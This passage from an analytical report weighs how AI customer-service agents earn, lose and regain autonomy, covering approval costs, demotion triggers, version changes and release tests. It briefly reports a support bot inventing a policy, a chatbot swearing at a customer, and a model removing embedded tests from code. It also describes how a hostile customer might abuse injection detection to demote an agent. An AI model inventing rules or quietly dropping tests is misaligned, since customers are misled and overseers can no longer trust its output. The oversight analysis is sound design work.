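Testing whether a longer approval period prevents serious incidents would require many companies. A vendor could assign new customers at random to two or four weeks in approval mode and count serious incidents in the following year. If 4% of the two-week group and 2% of the four-week group had at least one, the vendor would need about 1,140 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few vendors introduce that many comparable agents in a year. A smaller study could count ordinary errors, but these may not predict serious incidents.

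### Approving every reply permanently

Newlin's rule for customer emails is in effect a permanent delay. At one minute per draft and a wage of $30 an hour, approving all 200 drafts costs the shop $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. Customers who write at night wait until morning. Approval fatigue also makes each check less useful over the day.

Each approval costs 50 cents and is worth the agent's error rate times the catch rate times the cost of an error. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of errors, approval is worth its cost only when an average error costs more than about $42. A wrong refund easily costs that much, but a delivery date that is off by a day doesn't. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the threshold rises to about $167. By this reasoning, the shop should keep requiring approval for disputed returns and refunds above the cap, and stop requiring it for routine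 answers.

Defenders of permanent approval can reply that the type of question is a poor guide to how much an error will cost. Cursor's customers asked a routine question about logging in, and the wrong answer became international news. If one wrong answer in 1,000 causes $100,000 in damage, the average cost of an error rises by $100, which is enough to make approval worthwhile even for questions that look trivial.

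This argument is strongest for errors that a reviewer would recognise immediately, such as an invented policy. But the shop can catch those without approving every draft. It could let the agent answer alone only when its reply repeats a fact from a current help article, and send every other reply to a colleague. In the Cursor case, the bot would have found no article about a one-device rule, and the email would have gone to someone who knew the rule didn't exist.

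## When an agent loses a level or starts again

Most published schemes make an agent wait for a promotion but demote it immediately. Newlin writes that autonomy is "revoked in seconds and re-earned in weeks", and AWS also promotes slowly and demotes at once. The obvious reason is that a wrong demotion leads to some days of extra review, while a wrong promotion may harm customers.

### Fast demotion and slow return

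Suppose a colleague at the busy shop reports an odd refund, and the shop has to decide whether to put its agent back into approval mode while someone investigates. Reviewing all 200 drafts costs about $100 a day. If the agent is paying six wrong refunds a day, and a cap limits each to $100, the fault costs $600 a day. If reviewers catch every wrong refund, demoting the agent is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above one in six. If they catch 60%, the chance has to be above 28%. Without the cap, the fault would cost $6,000 a day, and a 3% chance would be enough at the same 60% catch rate.

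This is a good argument for demoting quickly, but it doesn't justify a slow return. If the investigation finds after two days that the refund was correct, the false alarm has cost $200. If the agent must then repeat four weeks in approval mode, the cost is $2,800, and staff who know this may hesitate to report the next odd refund. An agent demoted on a false alarm should therefore get its level back when the investigation ends, while one with a real fault should get it back only after the fix has been shown to work.

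A demotion also has to cover actions already under way. Shajari describes a system that authorises and queues a trading order, then cuts the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. If the software that submits the order treats it as already approved, the order goes through under authority the agent no longer has. Shajari's system therefore gives each state of the agent's authority a version number and rejects actions approved under an old one. The shop would need a similar check for refunds that the agent scheduled before staff demoted it.

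### What triggers a demotion

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's Framework, any significant incident automatically demotes an agent at the top level. The Alliance's article doesn't define "significant" or specify how far the agent is demoted. For all agents, the Framework also calls for a fallback to less autonomy when problems occur and a switch that lets staff stop the agent in under a second.

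Suppose it falls one level and needs eight weeks without an incident to return. If incidents occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ at both levels, the agent spends $1/\lambda$ days at the top on average before the next one. It then needs $(e^{\lambda T}-1)/\lambda$ days on average to complete $T$ clean days, because each new incident restarts the count. Its long-run share of time at the top is therefore

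$$\frac{1/\lambda}{1/\lambda+(e^{\lambda T}-1)/\lambda}=e^{-\lambda T}$$

With $T=56$ days, an agent with one incident a month would spend 15% of its time at the top level. With one every six months it would spend 74%, and with one a year 86%. Automatic demotion partly corrects for the weakness of an eight-week test, because a bad agent that passes by luck doesn't keep its level for long. The incident that triggers the demotion still affects customers.

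AWS demotes an agent when its total score falls below the bottom of its tier, when its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or when the system detects injected instructions. Promotion requires a total score five points above the bottom of the new tier, so an agent that enters the third tier at 76 is not demoted for its total score unless it drops below 71.

Five points can represent many errors. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, so one more wrong action among the last 50 lowers the total by half a point. If errors affect only accuracy, the agent could make ten more and still be at 71, so the safety floor has to catch anything urgent. The injection rule, however, may demote an agent too quickly. If the agent copies a customer's words into a search, and those words include a known injection phrase, a hostile customer might be able to demote an agent that did nothing wrong.

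Weber and Taneja demote a skill when its correction rate exceeds a limit, or when the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar requests becomes too high. They use a rate so that ordinary variation doesn't move the agent up and down, but they don't specify the limit. The table shows how much the limit matters by comparing a good agent that needs correction 4% of the time with a bad one that needs it 15% of the time. It assumes that the busy shop's staff check all 200 replies a day.

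| Demote when corrections exceed | Good agent wrongly demoted within four weeks | Bad agent demoted on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of 50 replies | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 10% of 50 replies | 80% | Over 99% |
| 10% of 200 replies | Under 1% | 97% |

With windows of 50, the shop runs the check 112 times in four weeks, so even a good agent has many chances to fail. The larger window is better here, although it takes a full day to fill, or five days if staff read only one reply in five after promotion. Because of this delay, the shop also needs an immediate trigger for serious errors.

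To regain its level, the agent has to meet the full promotion criteria again and get a new human authorisation. Weber and Taneja also distinguish three reasons why results may drift. If the shop has extended its return window to 45 days and the agent still says 30, the agent needs the new policy. If the agent itself has become worse, the shop should restore the earlier version and review more of its work. If reviewers have started to correct greetings they used to accept, the shop should revise its definition of a correction and recalculate the old results.

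### Changes that make an old record inapplicable

An agent can lose its claim to a level without making a mistake. Newlin resets a task's count to zero in four situations:

- The task's rules change materially, for example because it uses a new data source.
- The audience changes, as when someone starts forwarding an internal summary to a client.
- A connected tool changes.
- The output shifts more than usual and nobody can explain why.

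In the shop, such changes might be a new set of help articles, a first group of wholesale customers, a new payment system, or a sudden doubling of refunds. Newlin says a short reset means a few days of approvals, though his weekly post of figures would need ten weeks to requalify.

Neither his list nor the Framework's promotion criteria mention a change of language model, which is surprising because the model determines how the agent interprets everything else. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting every prompt (the written instructions an agent runs on) after a change of model, even if the prompts haven't changed. It treats changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest case, and advises testing the new model with the old prompts first. If a shop changes both on the same day and refund errors rise, it won't know which change to undo.

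Shajari also doesn't assume that an agent keeps its authority after its model, prompt, tools or memory changes, but he proposes reassessing only the evidence that depends on what changed. A new payment tool casts doubt on the shop's refund record, while its record on delivery questions remains useful. A new model casts some doubt on both, but doesn't affect what the shop has learned about its staff's catch rate or the gaps in its help articles.

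### Agents that got worse after a change

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the most detailed account of an agent deteriorating in service. Between March and April 2026, three changes made the company's coding agent worse for some users:

| Change | Intended benefit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | Faster answers | 34 days |
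| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, which a bug repeated at every turn | Faster, cheaper restarts | 15 days |
| Prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | Less wordiness | 4 days |

The first two changes didn't involve a new model. Anthropic at first found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop, but only when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation. Anthropic has since promised wider tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which are the same idea as Amazon's bake time.

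A shop that rents its agent from a vendor may not hear about such changes. It could ask for notice of them in its contract, and run the same invented cases every day to spot sudden changes in the results even without notice.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that the parcel company DPD immediately switched off the AI part of its customer service chatbot after it swore at a customer and wrote a poem about its own failings. DPD said it had used AI in the chatbot for years and blamed an error after a system update the day before. That explanation is DPD's own, and the customer had asked for the poem and the swearing, so an earlier version might have done the same if asked.

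New models can also lose a specific ability while improving overall. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tested whether successive models preserved small tests embedded in the code's documentation when writing code. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. Similarly, a shop's new agent might write better replies than its predecessor but no longer ask for a "yes" before it pays a refund.

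These cases show that such declines happen, but not how often. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back an AI agent for customer communications, most often because customer data had been exposed. The survey doesn't separate failures after an update from faults present from the start. Sinch, which commissioned it, argues that communications suppliers should provide more of the safety systems companies now build themselves. The share reporting rollbacks was higher (81%) among companies with mature safeguards, which Sinch attributes to better monitoring.

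### Release tests after every change

After every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools, AWS tests the new version in a separate environment on cases with known answers, including attacks. If the version passes, it becomes the "last known stable version". When a live agent's safety score later falls below the floor, the system demotes the agent and reinstalls that version. A shop can reinstall an old version only while its supplier still offers the model it uses.

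*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests drawn from core tasks and past failures, and adds major changes to the underlying documents to the triggers for rerunning them. The new version's answers may be worded differently from the old one's, since the tests check only for new violations, such as a factual error or a leak of personal data. The shop would therefore rerun the returns questions whenever someone rewrites the returns article.

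*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) provides some evidence that these tests work. Eighteen engineers used an automated test system for four months, and it raised 23 alerts about new versions before release. The teams judged eight genuine, 12 borderline and three false. In one case, someone had replaced a structured instruction in a customer-service agent's prompt with freely worded text. The agent then filled in account look-ups less accurately, which caused errors in later steps, and the team reverted the change within hours.

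On 150 cases that people had checked, testing each step found 89% of the faulty steps, compared with 41% for checking the final answer alone. But the pilot took place in one organisation, and nobody can tell from its alerts how many faulty versions passed.

Detecting a small decline takes a large test. Suppose a change lowers the share of test cases an agent passes from 90% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the shop would need about 1,800 cases for each version if it tested the two versions on separate samples. It would need fewer if it tested both on the same cases. Guo and colleagues use a quick set of ten cases as a first filter, which would catch only a badly broken version.

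### Fourteen weeks and a seven-week lead

Passing a release test doesn't settle whether the new version keeps the old one's level. The Framework's three waits add up to 14 weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days until February 2024, and 17 models led it between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days, the same length as the Framework's three waits combined.

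A shop doesn't have to switch whenever the lead changes. The leading models come from competing companies, and Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, even one within the margin of error. A shop that stays with one supplier is a fairer test. Epoch AI lists these release dates for OpenAI's main models: GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 after gaps of 98, 28, 84 and 49 days. If the shop had upgraded each time and restarted the Framework's schedule, its agent would have reached the top level only once, on the day GPT-5.1 replaced its model. The agent would have acted without approval for 105 of the 259 days.

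The conflict becomes smaller if the shop upgrades less often. The table assumes that the agent passes every requirement at the first opportunity.

| Time between upgrades | Share of time acting without approval | Share of time at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 14% | 0% |
| 13 weeks | 54% | 0% |
| 26 weeks | 77% | 46% |
| 52 weeks | 88% | 73% |

Skipping upgrades also has a drawback, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. This finding is also the best argument for never restarting the minimum time after an upgrade, because a company can reasonably expect a new model to be at least as good on average. But the company would then be relying on another model's record for behaviour it has not checked in the new one, and a model that is better on average can still have lost an ability, as the Haiku case shows.

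AWS's scheme largely avoids the conflict because its score covers only 50 actions, so a new version's record soon replaces the old one's. The small window also means that the score never contains much evidence about any version.

### Keeping part of the record

The shop has at least three options between a full restart and no restart, and it can keep the old version in service during the first two.

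The fastest way to test a new model is to rerun past conversations. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes this method for agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The new model receives the tool results recorded in a real case, and software compares its observations, inferences and final decision with the old model's. The shop could rerun thousands of conversations within a day, including every rare request in its archive. However, if the new model wants to open an order that the old one never looked at, there is no recorded result to give it. The customer's recorded replies also can't change in response to what the new model says. When the two models differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right, so someone has to judge a sample against the policy.

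Alternatively, the shop can run the new version in shadow mode for a week, which covers every weekday and about 1,400 current requests. This can reveal problems with live data that a rerun can't, such as attachments the new version fails to read. The shop pays for two models during that week and, as with a rerun, customers don't respond to the new version's replies.

A third possibility is to require staff approval again only for actions that are irreversible and costly. The new version answers routine questions immediately, while staff approve refunds until 300 have gone through without a serious mistake. At 20 refunds a day and a minute each, this takes 15 days and about $150 of staff time. The main risk is that routine answers, which go out without review, can be wrong, as when Cursor's support agent invented a policy.

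For a new model, the busy shop could reasonably use all three in turn. After a day of reruns and a week in shadow mode, the new version would take over routine answers, then refunds about two weeks later. Even with an upgrade every seven weeks, refunds would need approval for only 15 days out of 49. For a corrected help article, rerunning the conversations that used it should be enough.

None of these options leaves time for late complaints, which may take 35 days to arrive. The shop should therefore record which version wrote each reply. Otherwise, a parcel returned on day 45 may count against a version that did not write to that customer.
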